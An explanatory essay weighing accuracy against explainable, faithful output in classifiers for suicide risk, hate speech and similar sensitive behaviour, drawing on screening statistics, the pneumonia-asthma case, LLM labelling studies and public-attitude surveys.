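# Does a model's expressiveness matter as much as its accuracy in sensitive behavioural classification?

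## What is being compared when expressiveness is set against accuracy?

Behavioural classification means assigning a category to what a person says or does. A nurse does this when judging whether a patient is at risk of suicide, and a moderator does it when judging whether a post is hate speech. A machine-learning model now often makes the first judgement, and increasingly that model is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike most earlier classifiers, an LLM can give a paragraph of fluent reasons for its label. Anyone who builds or buys such a system has to decide how much those reasons are worth when one model gets a few more labels right and another gives output that a reader can follow and check.

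Sensitive behavioural classification covers a range of tasks. A chatbot company wants its system to notice when a user is thinking about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people toward professional care. A social network screens public posts for hate speech, and private messages for adults who are grooming children. An employer uses software to search staff activity logs for insider threats, meaning people who may steal data or sabotage systems.

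These tasks are sensitive partly because the cases are rare. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that, by OpenAI's count, about 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The signs are also easy to overlook because, according to OpenAI, they can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation.

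People also disagree about the right answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of hate speech, where annotators read the same content differently depending on their backgrounds and values. Their labels and explanations differ, but may all be valid. An accuracy score on such a task measures agreement with the reading the dataset's makers chose.

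Both missed risks and false alarms cause harm. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* admits that some content got past ChatGPT's blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a "high risk" label after hospital treatment for self-harm typically makes a patient a candidate for psychiatric admission, close observation by nurses or more intense supervision in the community. Someone wrongly labelled "low risk" may have to wait while others get help first.

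### Counting the errors

Suppose a model screens messages from 10,000 people, of whom 2%, or 200, really are at risk. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Give the model a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the counts come out like this:

| | At risk (200) | Not at risk (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
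| Flagged | 180 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 |

The model flags 670 people, of whom 180 are true cases. The chance that a flagged person is a true case, called the *positive predictive value*, is therefore about 27%. Nearly three in four flags are false, even though the model correctly classifies 95% of the people without risk, because they outnumber those at risk 49 to 1.

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, does not show this. The model above scores 94.9%, while a model that never flags anyone scores 98% despite missing all 200 people.

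Positive predictive value also changes with the population, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. About 95% of the same model's flags are right on a test set in which half the people are true cases, but fewer than 3% are right in a population where 0.15% of people are at risk. Researchers like balanced test sets because they give enough examples of each class, so a published predictive value can be far higher than a clinic or a platform would see. Spittal and colleagues criticise their own field for this, noting that many studies of suicide prediction use samples in which half the people are cases, and that the high predictive values in some of these studies may be an artefact of that design.

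The review by Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms had sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95%, and at the rates of suicide and self-harm in those studies, 6% to 17% of the flags were right. The reviewers also considered a hypothetical algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag a true case as a non-case (in the worked example above the ratio is 18). Among patients discharged after treatment for self-harm, about 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, about 17% of its flags would be right. The reviewers conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

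That verdict does not directly apply to language models, because most of the algorithms in the review forecast a later event from health records, which is harder than recognising intent that someone has put into words. But in both tasks the cases are rare, so even a fairly accurate model can raise more false flags than correct ones. Someone then has to sort the correct flags from the false ones, and may have only the message and the model's stated reasons to go on.

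### What "expressiveness" covers

Accuracy at least has formulas, but expressiveness is not an established metric in this field, and two people may use the word to mean different things. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) surveys the literature on explainable AI and lists some three dozen properties for assessing an explanation method, while noting that the field had no consensus on which properties an explanation should have. Expressiveness is not on the list, and the closest the paper comes is a remark that the medium, such as a plot or a sentence, can limit the "expressive power" of an explanation.

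In machine learning theory, "expressiveness" means the range of functions that a model can represent. A large network, for example, can fit patterns that a small one cannot. That is the wrong meaning here, because a model can be highly expressive in that sense and still output only "at risk".

Here expressiveness means a model's ability to give coherent, consistent and explainable output along with its label. In an invented example, someone posts that they have given their dog to their sister and cleared out their flat, and that they feel calmer than they have all year. A model labels the post "at risk" and gives two reasons, the giving away of a pet and the sudden calm.

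That output has *coherence* because it makes sense and the reasons support the label. If the model had listed the same two reasons and then written "not at risk", the output would be incoherent, whether or not the person was actually at risk. *Consistency* means that the same post gets the same label and the same reasons when the model is run again, when the post is reworded without changing its meaning, or when it is written in Spanish. This is a concern with LLMs because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, removing a comma from the input can change the output. *Explainability* means that a reader can learn from the output why the post got its label. With LLMs, the explanation is usually a *self-explanation*, meaning the reasons the model states for its own label.

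Other authors draw these distinctions differently, which makes papers hard to compare. Sokol and Flach call an explanation "coherent" when it fits what its reader already knows and believes, so a prejudiced reader could find a prejudiced explanation coherent. They call explanations "consistent" when similar cases get similar explanations and retraining the model produces comparable ones, and "stable" when repeating the same input gives the same explanation. They use "soundness" for how truthful an explanation is about the underlying model, which most of the language-model literature calls faithfulness.

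### Convincing, true to the model, or what a specialist would say

A self-explanation can be good in largely unrelated ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, from *faithfulness*, which is how closely it matches what drove the model's label. Most later work relies on this distinction.

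The post about the dog might also name a bereavement forum, and the model might have learned to flag almost any text containing that name. The stated reasons, the pet and the calm, would still convince most readers, but they would not be the real reasons for the label. Readers would have no warning that the model would also flag the next post from that forum, even if it were about a cake recipe.

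Readers cannot tell from the prose alone whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, stresses that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive while failing to capture the computations that influenced the output. A correct label does not show that the explanation is faithful either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. A model can also get a case wrong and faithfully report how it went wrong, which is useful to whoever has to fix it.

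Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Because that belief has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. So when a study asks readers to rate explanations, the ratings measure plausibility. Measuring faithfulness requires tests on the model itself, and those tests have their own problems. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model did, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful one.

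An unfaithful explanation can, in principle, still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its label is right and random punctuation marks when its label is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system works, but users would soon learn to distrust labels that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Herrewijnen and colleagues claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which this example shows is too strong as a general rule. But the imaginary system helps users only because its explanations look worse when the label is wrong, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that people often find LLM self-explanations persuasive when the label is wrong. For the models people use, it therefore seems safer to assume that unfaithful explanations can't be relied on.

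Plausibility also depends on who is reading. Technical vocabulary may impress a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind it. This is one reason to also assess *expert alignment*, which is whether an explanation relies on the criteria a specialist would use. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two models that both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians would give little weight. The other cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on a standard set of warning signs. A clinician could check only the second explanation against medical knowledge.

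In January 2026, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's accuracy on a task and the expert alignment of its explanations, which they measured using criteria that specialists had approved. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on seven tasks from cosmology, psychology and medicine. The two psychology tasks, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment and rating the politeness of a conversation, are the closest to behavioural classification. When simply asked for an answer and an explanation, the models scored between 0.83 and 0.92 out of 1 for expert alignment on these two tasks, and between 0.36 and 0.56 on sepsis. It is unclear whether assessing suicide risk would be more like the psychology tasks or the sepsis task, since it is a clinical judgement that a model has to make from everyday language.

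An explanation can align with expert judgement without being faithful to how the model reached its label. Havaldar and colleagues score the content of the stated reasons, so a model could score well by listing the textbook signs of suicide risk even if its label depended on the name of a forum. A faithful explanation citing the forum's name would fail the experts' criteria, although it would be the most useful one for the model's developers.

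### A small model that matched a large one on labels

Most published comparisons of models on sensitive tasks rank them by the labels they assign. *Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025) is a useful example because its headline result favours a very small model and its scores can be misread.

The source texts were 15,869 posts from five public datasets about stress, depression and related problems. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each post as three short scenes: a hopeful "safe" version, a "borderline" version with distress but no explicit harm, and an "unsafe" version. The models being compared never saw the original posts. GPT-3.5 also assigned each unsafe scene to one of six harm categories, putting 8,331 in suicide and self-harm but only 30 in criminal planning. Three trainee psychotherapists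 checked 210 of the texts and agreed with about 85% of the labels.

The team tested four models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network (1B to 70B for short). Each model worked first from instructions alone, then from instructions plus a few labelled examples. With the examples, the 1B model's score for sorting texts into safe, borderline and unsafe rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and the 70B model's rose from 0.66 to 0.87. Guessing would get a third right. The team *fine-tuned* only the 1B model, training it further on labelled texts from the same collection.

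The harder task was naming the type of harm. For the three categories with plenty of data, Pinzuti and colleagues ran five tests of 100 texts per category. The preprint, *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), and the journal version give different figures for the models that worked from examples, so the table shows both.

| Share given the right category | 1B, examples (preprint) | 1B, examples (journal) | 1B, fine-tuned (both) | 70B, examples (preprint) | 70B, examples (journal) |
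|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.81 | 0.955 | 0.968 |
| Regulated substances | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.78 | 0.705 | 0.693 |
| Violence and hate | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.99 | 0.857 | 0.799 |
| Average | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.86 | 0.839 | 0.820 |

A fine-tuned model that fits into less than 2 gigabytes of graphics memory matches one 70 times its size on average score, with 0.86 against about 0.84. The trainee therapists disputed about 15% of the labels, so the difference between those averages means little. The gap is larger on suicide and self-harm, where the small model scored 0.81 and the large one about 0.95. Out of 100 such texts, the small model mislabelled 19 and the large one about 5, though some of the 19 may still have been labelled "unsafe" under another heading, which would make the error less serious. The small model makes up the difference on violence because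 the average weights the categories equally, but a crisis service probably would not weight them that way.

The first column looks odd because, without fine-tuning, the 1B model in the preprint got every suicide text right and every other text wrong in all five runs. A model that answered "suicide" to everything would produce those numbers. Each score in the table is the sensitivity for one category, so it doesn't count texts that the model wrongly put in that category. Both versions of the paper nevertheless describe an earlier single run of this setup as showing "perfect performance in suicide detection".

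The journal figures are less stark. Five runs can average 0.867 with the reported standard deviation of 0.298 only if four of them scored 1.00 and one scored about 0.33, and the model now recognised some of the violent scenes. It still missed every text about drugs. The problem is not limited to the smallest model. With instructions alone, the 70B model scored 1.00 on suicide and 0.24 on substances. Adding examples lowered its suicide score by a few points and raised its substances score by more than 45. Pinzuti and colleagues do report precision, which is the same as positive predictive value, in a supplement to the journal version, and say that it ranks the models similarly. But the classes in these tests were roughly balanced, so that precision is little guide to a setting where one message in several hundred is a true case.

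Some of the categories are also questionable. In the examples in the preprint's prompt, a person sitting alone and trembling with a gun counts as "Guns & Illegal Weapons", while a person reaching for a gun in desperation counts as "Suicide & Self Harm". Many clinicians would worry about suicide in both cases. In the preprint, the 70B model with examples classified only 40% of the gun texts correctly, and it is hard to know how many of its errors would matter to a patient.

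Stated reasons might have helped to tell, but the models gave none. In the preprint, they were prompted for "Safe" or "Unsafe" and a category, and their answers were cut off after 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The fine-tuning also used labels without reasons. The study is therefore decent evidence that a model small enough to run on a personal device, so that private messages need not reach a company's servers, can come close to a much larger one at labelling texts of this kind. It doesn't show what the small model loses in explanation, because neither model was prompted for a reason.

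## Why might a correct label not be enough, and why might it be?

Pinzuti and colleagues scored their models only on labels. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists have argued for years over whether a comparison like that leaves out something important. Most of their examples come from medicine, such as predicting who will die of pneumonia or working out a dose of chemotherapy. Some of the arguments apply just as well to suicide risk or hate speech, but others apply only if someone eventually finds out whether the model was right.

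### Goals that a score leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that the people who build a model cannot write down everything they want from it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can train and test a model only against goals that they can express as a score.
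2. For some tasks, no score captures everything that matters.
3. An explanation can reveal where the model goes wrong on the part that the score leaves out.
4. For those tasks, people therefore need explanations as well as a good score.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. The same goes for the many false flags in the earlier screening example, which ordinary testing would reveal.

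Incompleteness takes several forms. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Fairness may be too abstract to encode fully, and developers may never have thought of the bias that turns up. A model may optimise a proxy for the real goal, like a clinical system that targets cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Behavioural classification has all of these problems. A company may want its chatbot to flag suicidal users without penalising people who merely mention a psychiatric diagnosis or making users afraid to confide in it.

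Step 3 is the weak point, because an explanation reveals only some of the gaps. If a model flags a cheerful post and cites the post's mention of bipolar disorder as the reason, a reviewer can spot a bias that nobody had thought to test for, provided the stated reason is the real one. But explaining a single label won't show whether users have stopped confiding in the chatbot since the flagging began. To learn that, the company would have to study its users.

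Doshi-Velez and Kim also consider explanation unnecessary in some cases, either when mistakes have no serious consequences or when people have studied a problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, so high stakes alone do not make explanation necessary. Someone who puts accuracy first can therefore accept their argument and reply that a well-tested suicide classifier qualifies for the same exception. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can test a behavioural classifier that well.

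### The asthma rule

A test set can hide a dangerous error, and the standard example comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each feature of a patient one weight. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.)

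Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The rule described the data correctly, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, because it would have taken that treatment away from them.

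The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern, though they could not look inside to check. They knew ways to correct for asthma, but they worried about patterns they had not discovered. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could fix it by changing one weight.

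Training data and test data usually come from the same source and share the same misleading patterns. A model that exploits such a pattern therefore gets a better test score, and correcting the error may lower it. Data on asthma patients who stayed at home would expose the problem, but hospitals cannot ethically withhold care to collect it, so the remaining option is to inspect the model. Caruana and colleagues conclude that in healthcare "model verification and debuggability are as important as accuracy". This is close to the claim that expressiveness matters as much as accuracy, but they mean the ability to inspect and correct a whole model, which a paragraph of reasons does not provide.

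One reply is that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but its users were about to use it to answer the wrong question. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. On this view, developers should work out which questions they can answer with their data and test the model on exactly those. That is sound advice, and it would have caught the asthma problem if somebody had thought about how hospitals treat asthma, but it helps less with patterns that nobody suspects. When Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on data from the same project two decades later, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, and they suspected a similar cause.

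Behavioural data can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose that a crisis line trains a model on its own records to predict which callers will harm themselves. If its counsellors prevent some self-harm by staying in close touch with everyone who mentions an earlier suicide attempt, those callers may harm themselves less often than average. The model may then learn to treat an earlier attempt as a sign of lower risk. Any counsellor would spot this error in a readable model, but spotting such errors requires prior knowledge. Doctors could see that the asthma rule was wrong because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In a field with less settled knowledge, readers might mistake a false pattern for a discovery.

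An LLM also produces its reasons one case at a time, whereas the rule learner produced its rule once for all patients. A reviewer would have to notice, over many calls, that people with earlier attempts kept getting reassuring labels. The reasons would help only if they included the earlier attempts.

### Searching for the worst disagreement

Readable models also make it easier to search for failures systematically. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose comparing a new model with a reference model that people already consider safe, and finding the input on which the two disagree most. In symbols, they look for the *maximum deviation*:

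max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all x in C

Here f is the new model, f₀ is the reference model and x is an input, such as one person's answers to a questionnaire. D measures how far apart the two outputs are, for example as the difference between two predicted probabilities. C, the *certification set*, contains every input the model might receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The reference could be a long-established scoring system, like the ones doctors use for stroke risk, or a model used for years without trouble.

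The argument for readable models is that rare, extreme errors matter when the stakes are high, that developers have to find these errors before they can fix them, and that a simple structure makes the search quick and exact. For example, a questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. If a new model is a *black box*, meaning that one can only feed in answers and see the output, finding its highest possible risk score for certain may require trying them all. If the model is additive, each answer contributes its own number of points, so one can find the highest score by adding up the points for the higher-scoring answer to each question, and the lowest by doing the same with the lower-scoring answers. When the reference model gives everyone the same baseline score, the largest disagreement between the two models must be at one of those extremes.

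Decision trees, which sort people into groups through a series of questions, are just as convenient. A tree with 8 final groups and one with 10 have at most 80 pairs of overlapping groups, and checking each pair gives the exact answer.

Wei and colleagues tried the method on American mortgage data. Their reference model was a decision tree that predicted little chance of approval for applicants whose debts were too high for their income. The new model was additive and gave a lot of weight to whether the applicant had requested preapproval. The search identified applicants who had both high debts and a preapproval request, for whom an expert might well prefer the tree's prediction. Elsewhere the new model seemed better, because the tree predicted the same 65% chance of approval for a wide range of applicants whom the new model distinguished. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large disagreement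 as a reason to investigate, and they advise against using it as another score for choosing between models.

The argument is hard to apply to LLMs that classify text, because nobody can list every message a person might write. For data that does not come in tables, Wei and colleagues suggest searching near real examples, but it is unclear which messages count as near a suicidal one when adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning. More importantly, the search is easy because of the model's structure. An LLM that writes fluent reasons is as hard to search as one that outputs only a label, so the argument supports simple models but not expressiveness itself.

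Comparing two systems to find where they disagree most suits insider-threat software better than text classifiers, if the software scores a table of counts such as night-time logins and copied files. A team with a text classifier can still run an LLM and an older, trusted system on the same stored messages, then read the cases where they disagree most. That could reveal real problems, but it guarantees nothing about messages outside the collection.

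### Labels that may not measure the behaviour

An accuracy score is only as good as the labels it is measured against. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the popular belief that AI can infer anything about a person from any data. They argue that this belief rests on *conceptual overfitting*, or forcing a complex concept, such as depression or political orientation, to fit data that represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it.

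One of their examples is a 2017 study by Andrew Reece and Christopher Danforth. They paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy" by their answers, and trained a model to predict the group from the colours in their social media photos. A clinician would treat such a questionnaire as one piece of evidence, alongside interviews, physical examinations and medical history. The model's accuracy therefore measures how well photo colours predict questionnaire results, which falls short of detecting depression.

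Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe similar shortcuts. When annotators disagree, companies usually take a majority vote, which gives each item a single label and removes the disagreement from the data. Some developers also base one inference on another, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call *proxy hopping*. In their example, researchers inferred a type of movement, such as walking, from a phone's motion sensor and then inferred emotion from the movement. If each step were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right only 64% of the time. Software that inferred stress from typing and then deception from stress would have the same weakness.

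An accuracy score measures agreement with labels that may not capture the behaviour, so a high score does not show that a model can detect it. This argument seems correct, and it applies to the comparison by Pinzuti and colleagues, where one model's good results partly reflected agreement with GPT-3.5.

But the argument weakens the case for accuracy scores more than it strengthens the case for explanations. Someone who puts accuracy first can reply that the remedy for bad labels is better labels. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's own example of good practice, AlphaFold, supports that reply. Its developers achieved a breakthrough in predicting protein structures by training it on careful labels, without written reasons. The labels came from a database to which more than 50,000 structural biologists had contributed since 1971.

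Explanations can make bad labels easier to notice. "Depressed, because the photos are bluish" lets readers ask what blue has to do with depression, which they couldn't ask if they saw only the label "depressed". An LLM that wrote about hopelessness and withdrawal instead would hide the problem. Bad labels are also a more serious problem in some tasks than in others. Someone who writes about a plan to die has given fairly direct evidence of suicidal thinking, but the labels in a deception dataset depend heavily on how its makers decided who was lying.

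### Trusting a process because it works

People who put accuracy first often point to ordinary medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. If careful testing is often a better guide than a good explanation, then choosing a less accurate model because people understand it better means accepting avoidable errors that harm patients.

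Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the comparison with aspirin has limits. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, whereas people decide how an algorithm works and could have built it differently.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general defence of opaque models, based on a view they call *computational reliabilism*. Its premise is that people have good reason to believe a result if the process that produced it gets most such results right. They add that people can establish this reliability without seeing inside the process, so a doctor can have good reason to believe the output of a black box. The evidence for reliability can include tests against known answers,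 checks on whether a result is an artefact of the model, the record of earlier uses and expert judgement.

They also doubt that explanations could do this job. To explain a black box, developers typically build a second program that describes the first. But if a doctor cannot see inside the second program either, they have no reason to believe its description, and a third program would have the same problem. An LLM's self-explanation raises this doubt more strongly, because it comes from the same opaque network it is meant to explain.

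Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely clear. In one passage they call transparency necessary for establishing reliability, which Véliz and colleagues find hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Their later *Response to our reviewers* (2021) presents reliabilism as a genuine alternative to transparency, and says that others may add to the list of evidence and rank its items.

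They are clear, however, that having good reason to believe a result doesn't by itself justify acting on it. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe. A moderator who is sure that a user is suicidal has a similar choice, perhaps between showing a helpline number and calling the emergency services. A correct label isn't enough here, because "at risk" covers both someone who has chosen a method and a date and someone with vague thoughts of death, and the first needs help faster. A sentence about what the person wrote would distinguish the two cases. A more detailed set of labels could also do this, if its designers had thought of the distinction in advance.

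A reliable model can also become less reliable when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly treats a patient's postcode as a warning sign because a toxic factory stands nearby. If the factory closes five years later, the model may overestimate the danger for people from that area, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Such unnecessary operations are hard to identify, and Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the problem. A faithful explanation that mentioned the postcode would at least give a doctor the chance to object. Hate speech classifiers can become less reliable in the same way when slang changes or a group starts using an old insult for itself.

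### Reasons for the case at hand

Many explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model makes its prediction. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* applies the criticism to mental health. Clinicians may think that a post-hoc explanation gives the reasons for an individual patient's prediction, but current methods cannot provide those reasons. If that is right, evidence that the system works across many patients is a better reason to trust it than an explanation of one prediction.

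The criticism does not rule out other uses of explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can read thousands of explanations, notice that asthma often appears among the reasons for low risk, and then change the inputs to test whether asthma lowers the predicted risk. A doctor who has one explanation for one patient can do little of this.

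*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's exact reasoning. It can improve users' practical understanding of the system, make doctor and model more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy needs to be tested by experiment, but the claim about justification seems stronger for written behaviour than for much of medicine. If the explanation for a flagged post is that the writer has given away a dog and feels suddenly calm, a moderator can check whether the post mentions both. If it does, those details support a decision to contact the writer, whatever actually made the model flag the post, but they do not show that the model will handle the next post sensibly.

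### Models that people can read directly

In a 2019 paper that Wei and colleagues cite, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly, rather than a choice between an accurate black box and an explanation of doubtful truth. A post-hoc explanation always differs somewhat from the model, so an unusual case may look harmless in the explanation while the model gets it badly wrong. A readable model avoids this mismatch because it serves as its own explanation. Durán and Jongsma share the worry about post-hoc explanations but draw the opposite conclusion, objecting that insisting on interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of using AI.

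That objection is strongest if readable models are much less accurate, but the results of Caruana and colleagues suggest that they need not be. Their readable model adds up one contribution for each feature of a patient, such as age, and one for each of a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Doctors can see every contribution as a graph and redraw any that look wrong. The table shows the AUC of this model and three others for predicting death from pneumonia and hospital readmission within 30 days.

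| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the readable model. On these two tasks, at least, using the readable model meant losing little or no accuracy.

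Free text is a harder case because the meaning of a word depends more on its context. The pneumonia data had 46 named features, such as temperature and heart rate, and a temperature of 40°C means much the same thing in every patient's record. "Calm" is a good sign in most posts but a worrying one after the writer has given away a dog. An additive model could learn a contribution for "calm" and "dog" together, but another writer might have given away a guitar, or "all my stuff", and nobody could read through all the combinations that matter. The readmission model already had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the most important ones for each patient. A small language model doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can read the billion parameters of even the 1B model that matched a much larger one on labels.

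One compromise is to have an LLM answer fixed questions about a post, such as whether the writer mentions a plan or has given away possessions, and have a readable model turn the answers into a risk score. Experts could then inspect and correct the weight of each sign, and could run the maximum-deviation search on the answers. The LLM's part would remain opaque, but a reviewer could check each answer against the post. But the system would miss any sign that its designers had not listed, and noticing unexpected signs is one of the main reasons to use an LLM. So Rudin's argument looks strong for tables of measurements, but the pneumonia and readmission results are weak evidence that the trade-off also disappears for free text.

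### When nobody sees the outcome

The medical arguments for accuracy depend on somebody eventually learning whether the model was right. For example, a hospital records whether a pneumonia patient survives or dies. Judgements about behaviour often get no such check, for reasons that vary by task.

| Task | What would confirm the label | Why it may never come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | An attempt or death | Help may prevent it, and a platform may never hear of it |
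| Grooming | An attempt to meet or abuse the child | Blocking the account cuts off the evidence |
| Insider threat | Theft or sabotage | A suspended employee loses the opportunity |
| Hate speech | Nothing that happens later | The label depends on how people read the post |

This weakens Durán and Jongsma's defence of black boxes in behavioural classification. Tests there compare the model's output with annotators' opinions rather than known answers, and a good track record may mean only that few people complained. Missed cases are especially hard to find. In the worked example with 10,000 people, there were 20 missed cases among the 9,330 people the model did not flag. A service that thoroughly investigated 500 of those people at random would expect to find about one missed case, which is far too few to estimate the model's sensitivity. Few organisations could claim to have tested such a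 classifier as thoroughly as a collision-avoidance system.

Explanations don't necessarily fill the gap, because a lack of outcomes doesn't make a model's stated reasons true. How much they can contribute depends on the kind of category. Whether a post breaks a hate speech policy is a question about the post and the policy, so a reason that quotes the offending words and names the rule they break does much to show that the label is right. Someone who disagrees can say where the reasoning fails. Even here, people may not agree on the answer. *To explain or not to explain?* notes that when medical experts share no accepted truth, an explanation may need an unworkable amount of detail, and the same could be true of a disputed post.

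Suicide risk is different because the label is also a claim about someone's state of mind and what they may do next. A model can quote a message accurately, reason sensibly from it and still be wrong about the person. Where records of later deaths and self-harm exist, they are a demanding test, and a better one than any explanation. The algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed had been tested against such records, and the reviewers rejected them on accuracy alone.

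## What do the public and the law ask for?

Researchers have asked members of the public to choose between accuracy and explanation, mostly for decisions in medicine, hiring and criminal justice. Lawmakers have required explanations for some decisions, usually without saying how to check that an explanation is true.

### Asking people to choose

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When explanations involved no trade-off, people wanted them. Representative samples from both countries rated the importance of understanding an AI system's decisions, even if it performs accurately, at about 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). In an earlier sample of 170 Americans, the median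 rating was 5 for a system that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises pictures. Ratings hardly changed when participants learned that a system was right 60% or 90% of the time.

Two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, measured how people trade explainability against accuracy. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse, for each of five decisions: allocating vaccines, sending out first responders in a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. People in the other studies, however, had cared most about explanations under those same conditions.

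The lean towards accuracy was modest, with averages 0.36 and 0.32 points from the midpoint. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, so many answers must have favoured explanation. One end of the slider was also an odd option, since few people would want a system that is "not at all accurate", however clear its explanations. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of "mistakes" may have made it sound more valuable.

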